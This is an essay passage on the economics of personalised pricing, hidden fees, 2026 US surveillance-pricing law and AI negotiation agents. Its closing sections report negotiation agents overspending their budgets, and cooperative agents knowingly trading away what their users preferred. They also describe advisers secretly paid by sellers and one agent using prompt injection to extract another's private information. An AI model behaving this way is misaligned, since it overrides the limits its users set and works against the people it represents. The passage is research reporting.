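A buyer who withholds all personal data may have a friend who shares theirs. Suppose half of all buyers value an item at $100 and the rest value it at $60. A seller who can't tell them apart charges $60, because everyone pays it, while a price of $100 would earn an average of only $50 per buyer. A buyer who values the item at $100 therefore gains $40.

Now suppose the buyer and her friend have the same taste 90% of the time, and the seller knows the friend's taste. In those 90% of cases, the friend also values the item at $100, so the seller charges the buyer $100 and she gains nothing. Withholding her own data helps her only in the other 10% of cases and is worth $4 to her on average, so she would gain more by selling it for a $5 voucher.

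*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a data market in which each person's data partly reveal other people's. Everyone therefore has less privacy left to protect, so the price of data falls and people share too much. Under some conditions, closing the market would leave society better off. Competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse.

Buyers can instead try to hide that their tastes match a friend's. *Learning From Social Interactions* (Lin, Duan and Huang, 2024) models a seller who sees how often two friends discuss a product online and what one of them has bought. Friends with the same taste enjoy talking about the product, so frequent talk suggests that their tastes match. Mainly buyers who value the product highly have a reason to go quiet, and they can end up worse off because they lose the pleasure of the conversation and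 the seller, who expects some of them to do this, doesn't treat their silence as reliable evidence that their tastes differ. The tactic costs him very little revenue, and Lin and colleagues conclude that he might as well tell buyers that he is watching how often they talk.

Kuwahara and Mikami go further and ask what happens if a platform may publish only information that reveals nothing about any single buyer. Suppose two buyers have values of 0.7 and 0.6. The platform adds these to get 1.3 and publishes only the decimal part, 0.3. That figure is equally likely whatever either buyer's value is, so by itself it reveals nothing about her value. The seller then asks both buyers for their values and uses each answer to set the other's price. If the second buyer says 0.6, the seller can work out that the first buyer's value is 0.7 and charge her that amount.

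Each buyer's answer affects only the other buyer's price, so neither can lower her own by lying. Kuwahara and Mikami prove that every division possible without the privacy rule is still possible with it, including the one where the seller takes everything. Their proof assumes that people answer honestly when they have nothing to gain by lying, but friends might lie to help each other. If the second buyer claimed a value of 0.9, the first would pay only 0.4, and the second would still pay 0.6. Buyers who trust each other could therefore protect themselves, though this would be difficult for strangers on a large platform.

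### Inferred traits and exploitable mistakes

People also reveal a lot about themselves without filling in a form. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could infer traits such as location, income and sex from real Reddit users' comments. GPT-4, which is much weaker than current models, was right on its first guess about 85% of the time and had the right answer in its top three about 95% of the time. Running standard anonymisation tools on the comments beforehand gave little protection.

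Correctly guessing someone's income isn't enough to predict what she would pay for a car, and background details barely helped the models that Binz and colleagues tested. She may therefore protect herself more by withholding her purchase history than by withholding her birthday.

A seller can also use data to find out where a buyer makes mistakes. Suppose she thinks a gadget is worth $100 to her, but after a month she will find that it is worth only $70. A seller who knows what she would pay charges $99, and she loses $29. This puts her below her security level, whereas the buyers in the earlier examples never did worse than if they had bought nothing, however much the seller knew. A ban on personal prices wouldn't help her if the seller charged everyone $99 and showed the gadget to those most likely to overrate it.

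Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025) study this kind of steering in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*. In their model, a platform offers products to a user who learns their quality slowly, and some products are "glossy", meaning they seem better than they are. The platform can identify these products from its data. If the gloss wears off quickly, the user benefits from the platform's knowledge, because the platform does better by offering good products. If the gloss lasts, the platform offers bad products that look good, and a larger number of products makes this worse.

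### Hiding alone and hiding together

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, suggests that shoppers who want to avoid a high personalized price could use a private browsing window or a virtual private network, which disguises their location. They could also shop elsewhere.

Hiding can also unravel, with buyers giving it up until none are left hiding. Return to the buyers with values between 0 and 1, and suppose the seller can perfectly predict the value of anyone who doesn't hide and charges them that amount. Suppose also that hiding is as bad for a buyer as losing 0.05. If the anonymous price is 1/2, only buyers with values above 0.55 hide. The seller can work this out, so he raises the anonymous price to 0.55. Now only buyers with values above 0.60 hide, so he raises it again, and this continues until nobody hides.

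Buyers who hide their data for other reasons prevent this, because some of them will only pay a low price and the seller doesn't want to lose them. The table shows the price offered to anonymous buyers when some share of buyers always hides, perhaps because their browser does it by default.

| Share who always hide | Anonymous price |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.52 |
| 100% | 0.50 |

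So a browser setting that hides everyone is worth much more to each buyer than a tool she must install herself. Liu and colleagues' cap would work here too. If the law held the anonymous price at 1/2, buyers with values above 0.55 could hide and pay that price. Buyers would gain about 0.10 in total after subtracting the trouble of hiding, compared with 0.125 if the seller had no data.

There is some evidence that people who obscure their own data also protect others. *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) studied an online travel company after European law began to require websites to ask for consent to tracking. The company could observe 12.5% fewer consumers, but it could follow the rest for longer, and they became more valuable to advertisers. This is probably because privacy-minded people had previously deleted their cookies, which made each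 of them look like several short-lived visitors and made the data less reliable. Once they could opt out instead, the remaining consumers became easier to predict.

Users who coordinate false signals can change what a model learns. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to recognise skills in tens of thousands of CVs from a freelancing platform. They found that a very small fraction of users could exert significant control over what the model learned by altering their CVs in an agreed way. A single user who did the same would have achieved almost nothing. However, the model predicted skills rather than prices, and buyers who agreed to look poor would each be tempted to sell their real data for a discount.

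### How common personalised pricing is

Nobody outside the companies that personalize prices knows whether withholding personal data prevents exploitation. The FTC wrote in *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) that the extent of personalized pricing "is not well understood". On October 28, it ordered nine companies to explain how they set prices and, in some cases, workers' pay (FTC, 2026). The companies are Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart (James, 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*). Each has 45 days from receiving its order to answer, and the order doesn't mean that the FTC suspects the company of breaking the law.

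In Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026), retail analyst Neil Saunders said that mainstream retailers don't use personalised pricing very widely, but that the practice is spreading because AI makes it easy. He added that shoppers can hardly detect it because they can't see the prices in other people's browsers.

The public cases are suggestive, but most fall short of proof. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) reports that New York's city council cited a whistleblower from a ride-hailing company who said its app charged people more when their phone battery was low. *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (Kim, 2026) reports that the price of a television in Target's app moved between $499 and $599 depending on where the shopper was. Setting a price by location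 doesn't require an estimate of what the individual would pay. Many of the companies suspected of surveillance pricing deny it.

The largest measured price differences come from pricing experiments on Instacart, a grocery delivery platform. Some users paid up to 23% more than others for the same product in the same shop at the same time, which could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year, according to the NYC Food Policy Center's *New York Takes On Surveillance and Dynamic Pricing*. A company that shows people different prices at random can learn how customers in general respond without predicting anything about the person who pays more.

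### The law in December 2026

American law takes two approaches, disclosure and prohibition. New York State has required disclosure since November 2025. A business that sets a price with an algorithm using a customer's personal data must display a notice: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data."

The FTC's draft statement, published on August 19, 2026, would apply a fuller version of this idea nationally. Where shoppers reasonably expect everyone to see the same price, a business that personalises it should disclose that it does so, on what basis, and with what types of data. Not disclosing this would probably break the existing ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Telling a customer that a price is "specially selected" for her wouldn't be enough. The draft's examples of problematic pricing include a grocer that charges more for milk because several children live in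 the household, and a hotel that charges more because a guest is travelling to a funeral. The FTC says Congress hasn't given it the power to ban personalised pricing outright, and it takes no position on whether a fully disclosed personal price can still be unfair. The draft isn't binding, and the FTC hadn't published a final version by mid-November.

A notice helps a buyer only if she reads it and can act on it. She can try another shop if there is one, but if there is only one seller, its personalized price is often still worth paying. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and a "Sponsored" label barely changed what people chose.

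On November 12, 2026, the New York City Council voted 44 to 5 for a ban. The summary in intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026) defines surveillance pricing as pricing by an algorithm that uses personal data to offer different customers different prices for the same goods or services. *New York City's surveillance pricing ban bill and the FTC's draft policy* (2026) sets out the details:

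- Personal data means anything that someone could reasonably link to a specific consumer or device. This seems to cover a price based on a friend's purchases, since those are the friend's personal data.
- Loyalty schemes that customers choose to join may reward past purchases, but may not combine them with other data.
- Discounts for groups such as veterans or teachers are legal if the customer volunteers the information and the business doesn't infer it.
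- Insurance and prices based on credit reports are exempt.
- The city can fine a business up to $1,000 per violation, and customers can ask which of their data a business considered in setting a price.

In mid-November the bill was waiting for the mayor's signature, and it takes effect a year after becoming law. The state legislature passed its own ban in June, but Smalley reports that it was still on the governor's desk on November 13. Seattle's ban became law in October. EPIC's *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing* also lists Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey. The Maryland and New Jersey laws concern groceries. California's bill passed both houses but missed the August 31 deadline for a final vote (Novak, 2026, *California's Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom's Desk*).

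The exemption for volunteered information lets buyers prove something favourable about themselves, so some unravelling remains legal. If every teacher and student claims a discount, only people who don't qualify for one pay full price.

### Do bans hurt poorer buyers?

Businesses argue that a ban would mostly abolish discounts. The Partnership for New York City's *Partnership Testimony on Surveillance Pricing* (2026) predicts that companies facing both city and state rules would drop all data-based pricing programmes rather than risk a fine. The arithmetic at the start of this section supports part of the argument. When the seller had no data, he charged 1/2 and half of the buyers went without. If poorer people tend to be willing to pay less, they are the ones a single price excludes, as it excluded the car buyer with a limit of $8,000.

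The best field evidence is mixed. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2023) tested personalised prices on the customers of an online recruitment firm. Compared with the best single price, personalised prices left more than 60% of customers better off, but they raised profits by 19% and left customers as a whole worse off. The customers were employers looking for staff, so we can infer little from the result about poor households. The FTC's draft, which reviews the limited research, concludes that some consumers gain while others lose, and that consumers are less likely to gain as the methods become more sophisticated.

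The argument also assumes that people who would pay more are richer. Often they are more desperate or have fewer alternatives. In the FTC's examples, the people who pay more include those who can't leave home to buy food and those who need a ride to hospital. A poor family without a car may be willing to pay more for delivered milk than a rich family that lives next to a supermarket, and a seller who predicts this would charge the poor family more. A ban would help that family, but it would hurt a poor buyer who gets a lower price because of her low income, unless the shop still offers a discount to a group she belongs to, such as students or pensioners.

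## Does competition protect consumers who overlook hidden charges?

A seller can profit from buyers' mistakes without data about any particular buyer, as long as he knows that some buyers look at the advertised price and forget what they will pay later. Printer makers sell cheap printers and expensive ink, and banks advertise their accounts without mentioning the fees for a bounced cheque. A competitor could win these customers by pointing out the charges and offering a better deal, but Gabaix and Laibson, in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), explain why it may have no reason to do so. A *shrouded attribute* is a feature of a product, usually a charge, that a firm hides although it could disclose it at almost no cost.

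Hidden charges are easy to miss. Gabaix and Laibson cite a survey in which only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the printer. In another survey they cite, about half of British bank customers knew nothing about their bank's charges for common services.

### A hotel that hides its extras

Suppose a hotel room costs $100 a night to provide. The hotel charges $20 for extras such as parking and phone calls, which cost it nothing. Half of the guests are *naive*. They compare room prices without thinking about the extras, then buy them anyway. The other half are *sophisticated*. They expect the extras to be expensive and avoid them, perhaps by taking a taxi and bringing their own phone, an inconvenience they would pay $5 to avoid.

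Many hotels compete, so none makes a profit. A hotel earns an average of $10 per guest from the extras, so competition pushes the room price down to $90. Naive guests pay $110 in total. Sophisticated guests pay $90 and put up with $5 of inconvenience, so their stay costs $95.

Competition forces the hotels to give back everything they earn from the extras, but they do so through the room price, which is the same for everyone, so half of the money goes to guests who bought no extras. If all the guests were naive, the room would cost $80 and each guest would pay $100 in total, which is the cost of serving her. By the second of the three baselines, a naive guest loses $10 because the hotels can count on her to overlook the extra charges.

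### Why an honest rival doesn't win her

Now suppose a rival hotel charges $100, includes the extras, and truthfully advertises that guests elsewhere end up paying $110. A naive guest would save $10 by switching. But once the advertisement has taught her about the extras, she can save $15 by staying where she is and avoiding them, so the rival pays for the advertisement and gets no business from it.

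Her own hotel does worse too, because it now sells her a $100 room for $90 and nothing else. It would like to turn her away, but it can't tell her from a naive guest when she books. Teaching a customer about hidden charges makes her better off but less profitable, so no firm wants to do it, even if advertising is free. Gabaix and Laibson call this the *curse of debiasing*.

The argument needs enough naive guests to pay for the cheap room. Let α be their share, *P* the price of the extras and *e* the inconvenience of avoiding them. The room costs 100 − α*P*, so a sophisticated guest's stay costs her 100 − α*P* + *e*. That is less than the honest hotel's $100 if

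α > *e*/*P*.

Here *e*/*P* is 5/20, so hiding the extras is profitable as long as more than a quarter of the guests are naive. Below that share, sophisticated guests prefer a hotel that discloses its charges, and hiding them is no longer profitable. Hotels then charge $95 for the room and advertise the extras at $5, a price just low enough that nobody bothers to avoid them.

### Teaching only some of the guests

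A consumer agency doesn't need to make a profit, so it could do the teaching instead. The table shows what happens as its campaign reduces the share of naive guests.

| Share of naive guests | Room price | Total cost to a naive guest | Total cost to a sophisticated guest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $90 | $110 | $95 |
| 30% | $94 | $114 | $99 |
| 20% | $95, with extras openly priced at $5 | $100 | $100 |

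A moderately successful campaign can hurt the naive guests it misses. If it reaches 40% of naive guests, their share of all guests falls from 50% to 30%. Those it reaches save $11 each, but those it misses pay $4 more than before, because fewer guests now pay for the extras that keep the room price down. Avoiding the extras also wastes an average of $3.50 per guest, up from $2.50, because more guests do it. If the campaign reaches more than half of the naive guests, the hidden charge disappears and everyone pays $100.

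Making the extras easier to avoid can also backfire. If an app finds free parking nearby and cuts the inconvenience to $1, sophisticated guests have even less reason to leave, and hiding the charge works as long as more than 5% of guests are naive.

### Do hidden charges wear away?

The economist Carl Shapiro argued in 1995 that competition should remove such charges because they cause waste. A firm that charged honestly could save its customers the waste and keep part of the saving as profit. In the hotel example, the waste is the $5 of inconvenience, which an honest hotel spares its guests. But a sophisticated guest who switched to it would also lose a $10 discount that other people pay for, so she stays where she is.

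Customers may learn to avoid a hidden fee, though. Suppose a bank charges a hidden fee of $20 a month, which a careful customer can avoid with $5 worth of effort a month, and accounts last a year. If naive customers catch on after six months, each of them pays $120 in fees, while a careful customer spends $60 worth of effort avoiding the fee all year. By Gabaix and Laibson's condition, the hidden fee then survives only if more than half of new customers are naive. If naive customers catch on after three months, the fee can't survive.

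Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that people pay fewer such bank fees the longer they have had an account. But new customers keep arriving, older ones forget, and firms invent new charges. They suggest that each charge starts out hidden and expensive, then becomes cheaper as people notice it. A weaker player who learns about one charge at a time may therefore always face newer ones they haven't noticed.

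Other economists have suggested that firms are the short-sighted ones, and would earn more in the long run from low charges and a good reputation. One large company tried something like this and gave it up.

### Shipping fees and ticket fees

Some of the early evidence comes from online auctions. In *A Test of the Revenue Equivalence Theorem using Field Experiments on eBay*, Hossain and Morgan sold 40 music CDs and 40 Xbox games. They varied how the minimum total price was split between the opening bid and the shipping charge, which shouldn't matter to a buyer who adds the two together. Buyers responded more to the listed price than to the shipping charge. *Shrouded Attributes and Information Suppression* (Brown, Hossain and Morgan, 2010) then varied whether buyers could easily see the shipping charge. Raising a hidden charge increased the seller's revenue, and the number of bidders didn't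 explain the increase. Sellers with low shipping charges did better by disclosing them.

The ticket resale site StubHub ran a far larger test. Since January 2014, like the honest hotel, it had included all fees in the first price a visitor saw. For about ten days in August 2015, it hid the fees, which were about 15%, from half of its American visitors until checkout. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) analysed the results for several million users.

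| | Effect of adding the fees late |
|---|---|
| Revenue per user | +21% |
| Chance of buying at least once | +14% |
| Amount spent by those who bought | +5% |

Many people backed out when they saw the fees. On the final page, 18.5% of those seeing the fees for the first time completed the purchase, compared with 33.4% of those who had seen the full price from the start. But many more people in the first group reached that page, and enough of them bought tickets to raise revenue. They also chose better seats, because every ticket had looked cheaper while they were browsing. More expensive tickets accounted for at least 28% of the extra revenue.

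Experience protected buyers only a little. Showing fees late raised revenue by 22% among new visitors and by 15% among people who had visited the site at least ten times. StubHub's reputation did not seem to suffer either. Buyers who had been shown the fees late were slightly less likely than the others to abandon the site over the next year, although Blake and colleagues warn that this could have other causes. After the test, StubHub switched the whole site to showing fees late.

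Nobody can avoid StubHub's fee, so sophisticated buyers don't get a bargain at other people's expense the way sophisticated guests do in the hotel example. Hiding the fee harms people by leading them to buy tickets they would have turned down, or more expensive ones than they would have chosen, if they had seen the full price first. The experiment measured how much more they spent, not how much worse off they were.

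Revealing a fee late doesn't always increase sales. Blake and colleagues describe a study of more than 34,000 customers of a German cinema that hid its surcharge for 3D films until checkout. More people started to buy a ticket, but more also dropped out, and the two effects cancelled out. The result may differ from StubHub's because a cinema customer has one film in mind and can easily reconsider it, while a StubHub customer has to go back and compare many tickets whose prices still leave out the fee.

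### Bad products that survive because they deceive

The hotels gave back what they earned from the extras through lower advertised prices. *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2016) studies markets where firms can't do this because something stops the advertised price from falling far enough.

Suppose a financial product costs $10 to provide, and firms can add $40 of charges that naive customers overlook and can't avoid. Full competition would drive the advertised price down to −$30, so firms would pay people $30 to sign up. But that might attract people who take the money and never use the product, so suppose firms won't advertise a price below zero. Each firm then earns $30 per customer, however many rivals it has.

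A firm could still compete by disclosing every firm's charges and undercutting its rivals. It would win the whole market, but informed customers won't pay more than the product is worth. The table assumes 1,000 customers, split equally among the firms that hide their charges.

| Product's worth to a customer | Number of firms | Profit from hiding | Most a firm could earn by disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
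| $20 | 2 | $15,000 | $10,000 |
| $20 | 10 | $3,000 | $10,000 |
| $8 | 10 | $3,000 | Nothing |

If ten firms sell a worthwhile product, they won't all keep their charges hidden, because any one of them would rather disclose the charges and take the whole market. This result is the best theoretical support for the view that competition exposes hidden charges. But if the product is worth less than it costs to provide, no firm can sell it to people who understand the price, so no firm will explain it, even if there are hundreds of them. Naive customers pay $40 for something worth $8. They would have been better off buying nothing, so they fall below their security level, which counts as exploitation under the first baseline.

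A better product in the same market can make matters worse for naive customers. Suppose the ten firms whose product is worth $20 also sell a simpler one that is worth $25, costs $10 to provide and has no hidden charges. Competition keeps its price at $10, so sophisticated customers buy it and gain $15. Naive customers choose the other product because they think it is free and expect to gain $20. A firm that disclosed the hidden charges would only send these customers to the simple product, on which it makes no profit. Without the simple product, one of the firms would have disclosed the charges.

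Heidhues and colleagues apply this to investment funds, where American law prevents a fund from offering discounts to new investors at the expense of existing ones. They argue that this helps explain how actively managed funds with high annual fees remain profitable alongside cheap funds that follow a market index. Because the worse product is the more profitable one, firms also spend more on advertising and sales commissions for it. A firm has a reason to teach customers about the fees only if it can provide the better product more cheaply than its rivals and would gain more from that advantage than from its share of the profits from hidden fees.

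### When firms can tell who is naive

The discussion so far has assumed that firms know only what share of their customers is naive. In *Naïveté-Based Discrimination*, Heidhues and Kőszegi (2017) ask what happens if firms can predict which customers will make mistakes. This differs from predicting what someone is willing to pay, because a naive customer doesn't value the product more than anyone else does.

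Their example is a bank account with an overdraft. All customers find some overdrafts useful, but they plan fewer as the fee rises from zero, and none once it reaches $2 per dollar borrowed. Naive customers also overdraw $2 by accident, whatever the fee. The bank has no costs, half its customers are naive, and competition forces it to return its income as a bonus for opening an account.

| | Overdraft fee per dollar | Bonus | Customer's gain from the account |
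|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, bank can't tell | $1 | $2 | $3.50 |
| Sophisticated, bank can't tell | $1 | $2 | $5.50 |
| Naive, bank can tell | $2 | $4 | $3.00 |
| Sophisticated, bank can tell | $0 | $0 | $5.00 |

Better prediction makes both groups 50 cents worse off, and the banks still earn nothing. When a bank can't tell its customers apart, it keeps the fee moderate, because a high fee deters customers who planned to use the overdraft. Once it knows that a customer is naive, it doubles the fee because it can rely on her accidental overdrafts. She gets all of that money back in her bonus, but she stops making useful overdrafts and loses more from this than she gains by no longer subsidising others. Sophisticated customers are worse off because they lose the subsidy.

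Prediction has the opposite effect in the hotel example. If hotels could recognise naive guests, they would compete for them by offering rooms at $80, and these guests would pay $100 including extras instead of $110. Sophisticated guests would also pay $100, up from $95, and nobody would waste effort avoiding the extras. Heidhues and Kőszegi prove that perfect identification removes the waste whenever it comes only from sophisticated customers avoiding a charge, although imperfect identification can increase it. Under a monopoly, however, naive customers never gain from being identified, because nothing forces the firm to return the money.

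A firm's ability to spot a consumer who often makes mistakes won't necessarily hurt her. The effect depends on whether the charge also discourages something useful and on how much firms compete for her business. Direct evidence that firms sort customers by naivety is limited, but Heidhues and Kőszegi think firms probably do, since they have the data and the incentive.

### What happened when America limited card fees

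A legal cap limits the charge directly. If the hotels could charge no more than $5 for extras, the room would cost $95 and everybody would pay $100. Naive guests would save $10 and sophisticated ones would lose $5. Critics of caps usually object that firms will recover the money elsewhere, and in this example the hotels recover all of it.

The US Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure Act of 2009 allowed researchers to test this because it covered consumer cards but not small-business cards, which work in much the same way. Among other restrictions, it prevented banks from charging a fee for exceeding a credit limit unless the customer had agreed to such fees in advance. *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, 2015) compared how consumer and small-business cards changed between 2008 and 2012, using monthly records of 160 million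 accounts at the eight largest American banks.

The limits reduced annual fees by 1.6% of the amount borrowed, or about $11.9 billion nationwide. People with weak credit scores saved about $58 per account per year, and everyone else saved about $8. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that banks raised interest rates or cut credit limits to compensate. Their best estimate is that banks recovered none of the lost fees through interest, though the data can't rule out a recovery of up to 61%.

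If competition had already been returning banks' fee income to customers, banks should have recovered all the fee income they lost. The result suggests that it hadn't, so the card market looks more like the financial product with a minimum price than like the hotel. Two years of data can't show whether banks left the market or changed their cards later. Other markets may also respond differently. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study of a cap on the debit card fees that shops pay, which found that banks recovered about 30% of the lost revenue.

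The same law also required monthly statements to show how long it would take to clear the debt by making only the minimum payment, and how much the customer would have to pay each month to clear it in three years. The share of customers paying the three-year amount rose by only 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3%. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this saved customers at most $57 million a year in interest, about 0.5% of what the limits on fees saved them.

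### Showing the whole price

StubHub's customers responded much more strongly to information than these cardholders did. The site showed them a single total while they were still choosing, whereas the card statement told people already in debt what a habit was costing them. Timing and simplicity probably matter more than the amount of information.

A Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in May 2025 required sellers of event tickets and short-term lodging to include compulsory fees in the prices they advertised. Such a rule also removes the reason to hide fees, because a firm that includes them no longer looks more expensive than its rivals, as StubHub did when it included them on its own.

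Optional extras are harder to deal with. A hotel can include a compulsory cleaning fee in its room price, but not the parking and phone calls that only some guests will buy. Gabaix and Laibson note that a printer's running costs can be given as a price per page, but no single figure can cover a bank account with fees for thousands of services. They also suggest making the market for extras more competitive, for example by letting other firms sell ink for any printer, but worry that this would discourage innovation. They are wary of caps too, though they mention that Singapore limits what hotels can add to the cost of an international phone call. The later American card law is a good reason to be less wary of caps, at least where firms profit heavily from charges their customers didn't expect.

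## Can people make up the difference with AI advisers and delegates?

The law can cap a hidden charge or make a firm display it, but a consumer could also use her own AI to look for it. That AI might be an *adviser*, which makes recommendations and leaves the decision to her, or a *delegate*, which negotiates and agrees terms for her.

### What each kind of help changes

An adviser improves the weaker player's reasoning, while a delegate takes her place in the game. In the earlier car example, the buyer's limit is $10,000, and the seller predicts her and names a single price. The amount he could get for the car elsewhere is equally likely to be anywhere from $6,000 to $10,000.

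| Her help | Most she will pay | Her average gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | Just under $100 |
| An adviser that knows what he could get elsewhere | $10,000 | Just under $100 |
| A delegate that can't pay more than $8,000 | $8,000 | $1,000 |
| Both | Just above what he could get elsewhere | Almost $2,000 |

The adviser alone doesn't help her here. Even if she learns the seller would have taken $7,000, he knows she will still accept $9,900. An adviser would help if it found another dealer with a lower price, or stopped her from buying something she would regret. The delegate works as a commitment, like the negotiators with limited authority in Schelling's essay.

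This works only if the delegate can't ask her for a higher limit during the sale, but a delegate that never asks her anything may buy the wrong car. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, is considering how often an agent should consult its user and how suspicious it should be of the other side's agent, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* story.

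An AI delegate may also be easier to predict than a person. If a buyer uses a popular model, the seller can buy access to the same one and rehearse the negotiation thousands of times, much as the attackers in Go practised against KataGo. Keeping her instructions to the delegate secret makes these rehearsals less accurate.

### A market run by delegates

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested delegates with real goods. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each received a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. A Claude agent then traded on each employee's behalf in the office's messaging system, without asking anyone to approve a deal.

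The market ran four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. One of the all-Opus runs was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then met to exchange their goods, including one man who received a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

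Opus, the better model, got better prices than Haiku. Anthropic estimated from the 161 items that sold in at least two runs that Opus earned $2.68 more per item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, each roughly an eighth of the $20.05 average price. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and for $38 when Haiku did.

The participants hardly noticed the difference between the models' deals, although they saw the results of all four runs before rating them. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who were represented once by each model in the mixed runs, 17 preferred Opus's result and 11 preferred Haiku's. Tossing 28 coins would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

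Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference. Sellers who did this got about $6 more for their items, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews, which explained nearly all of the gap. Buyers who did it didn't pay significantly less. The participants were volunteers from one AI company trading with their colleagues, so the experiment shows little about how these agents would cope with a seller determined to exploit them.

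In a sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices had agents trade books for them. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its user's on 61% of pairs, against 50% for guessing. The agents' limited knowledge of their users' preferences did more harm than bad trading. Anthropic then re-ran the markets dozens of times and again found that the choice of model mattered more than the instructions.

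Agents told to be ruthless did have a slight advantage this time, 凤凰网 reports. Some of the more cooperative agents knowingly accepted books their users liked less so that everyone would get one. A user might approve of that among colleagues, but probably not in a negotiation with a car dealer.

### How delegates lose money

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and property between AI agents. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. Compared with negotiations in which both sides used the same strong model, DeepSeek-R1, buyers with a weaker model paid about 2% more, and sellers with a weaker model received 9.5% less on average and 14.13% less in the worst case.

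For sellers, these losses are larger as a share of profit than as a share of the price, because their costs stay the same when the price falls. In the baseline, the average price was about $1.42 million. If the average cost were $1.1 million, a price 14% lower would cut the seller's profit by about 62%. The high average price also means the results mostly reflect the property sales, not the phones.

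The agents failed in four main ways:

- They ignored their limits. This was most common with Qwen2.5-7B, which went over budget in about 12% of cases when buying. In an example from Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an agent with $500 to spend bought an iPhone for $900.
- They paid more than the retail price, often after telling the seller how much they could spend.
- They kept haggling after the seller had named a final price, until the negotiation ran out of rounds.
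- They settled early if they had plenty of money. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller with the most generous budgets than with the tightest. Part of this gap is automatic, since an agent that respects a low budget can only accept a low price.

A delegate that ignores its limit can't commit anyone to that limit. The early settlements may be a reason to give a delegate a lower limit than the true one, which the car buyer should do anyway.

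The models in this study are now well out of date, and even at the time the better ones made fewer of these mistakes. More recent work has found subtler weaknesses. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), agents that knew the other side's preferences modelled them accurately from early on, but this did not reliably get them better deals. They often offered what the other side wanted without asking for something valuable in return, and the final terms depended heavily on the opening offers. Having the agents state what they wanted in exchange for each concession didn't make the agreements more efficient.

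Agents may also waste a good outside option. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) varied how good each side's alternatives were and how much time pressure each side faced. Most models barely adjusted their opening offers, and they conceded more from a strong position than from a weak one. An adviser that finds a cheaper dealer would do little to help a delegate like that.

These weaknesses also limit the predictor if it negotiates through similar software. A seller's agent can have exact information about what a buyer wants and still fail to profit from it. But this protection may not last as models improve. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of simulated supply-chain contracts, found that more capable models captured more of the available gains and were better at avoiding contracts that left them worse off than no deal.

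### Who checks the adviser?

Someone who can't tell whether a seller is exploiting her may be equally unable to judge her own AI. The AI may be weak, which the people represented by Haiku didn't notice. The other side may also have paid to influence the AI's advice. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect firms to compete over how they make money from agents, and one obvious way is to take a commission from sellers. In the bookshop experiment described earlier, most people didn't notice that a chatbot was promoting sponsored books.

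Finally, the other side may manipulate the AI directly. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran more than 180,000 negotiations between agents instructed by entrants in a competition. Familiar principles of human negotiation, including warmth, still mattered, but the agents also used tactics that only make sense against a machine. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), one agent tried to make another reveal private information through *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions for the other agent in an ordinary message.

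Heiner's condition for when a rule is better than judgement shows how few bought advisers it takes to make advice worthless. In the earlier example, one of every ten extras that a dealer offers is worth buying. A good one gains the buyer $300 and a bad one costs her $200. Suppose an honest adviser always recommends the good extras and never the bad ones, while a bought adviser recommends everything. If a share *s* of advisers are bought and she can't tell which, following their advice earns her an average of

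0.1 × $300 − 0.9 × *s* × $200 = $30 − $180*s*

per offer. That is positive only if fewer than one adviser in six is bought. Otherwise, she should ignore the advice and refuse every extra. She could test her adviser on questions she knows the answers to, but a bought adviser can answer those honestly and save its bias for the sale.

### Advisers who expose each other

She may not need an honest adviser if she can consult several dishonest ones who want different things. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied parties who know the facts and may stay silent, but can't lie because the listener could check what they say. Even with only one party, a sophisticated listener who knows what that party might be hiding can learn the facts, through the same unravelling as with the drivers' premiums.

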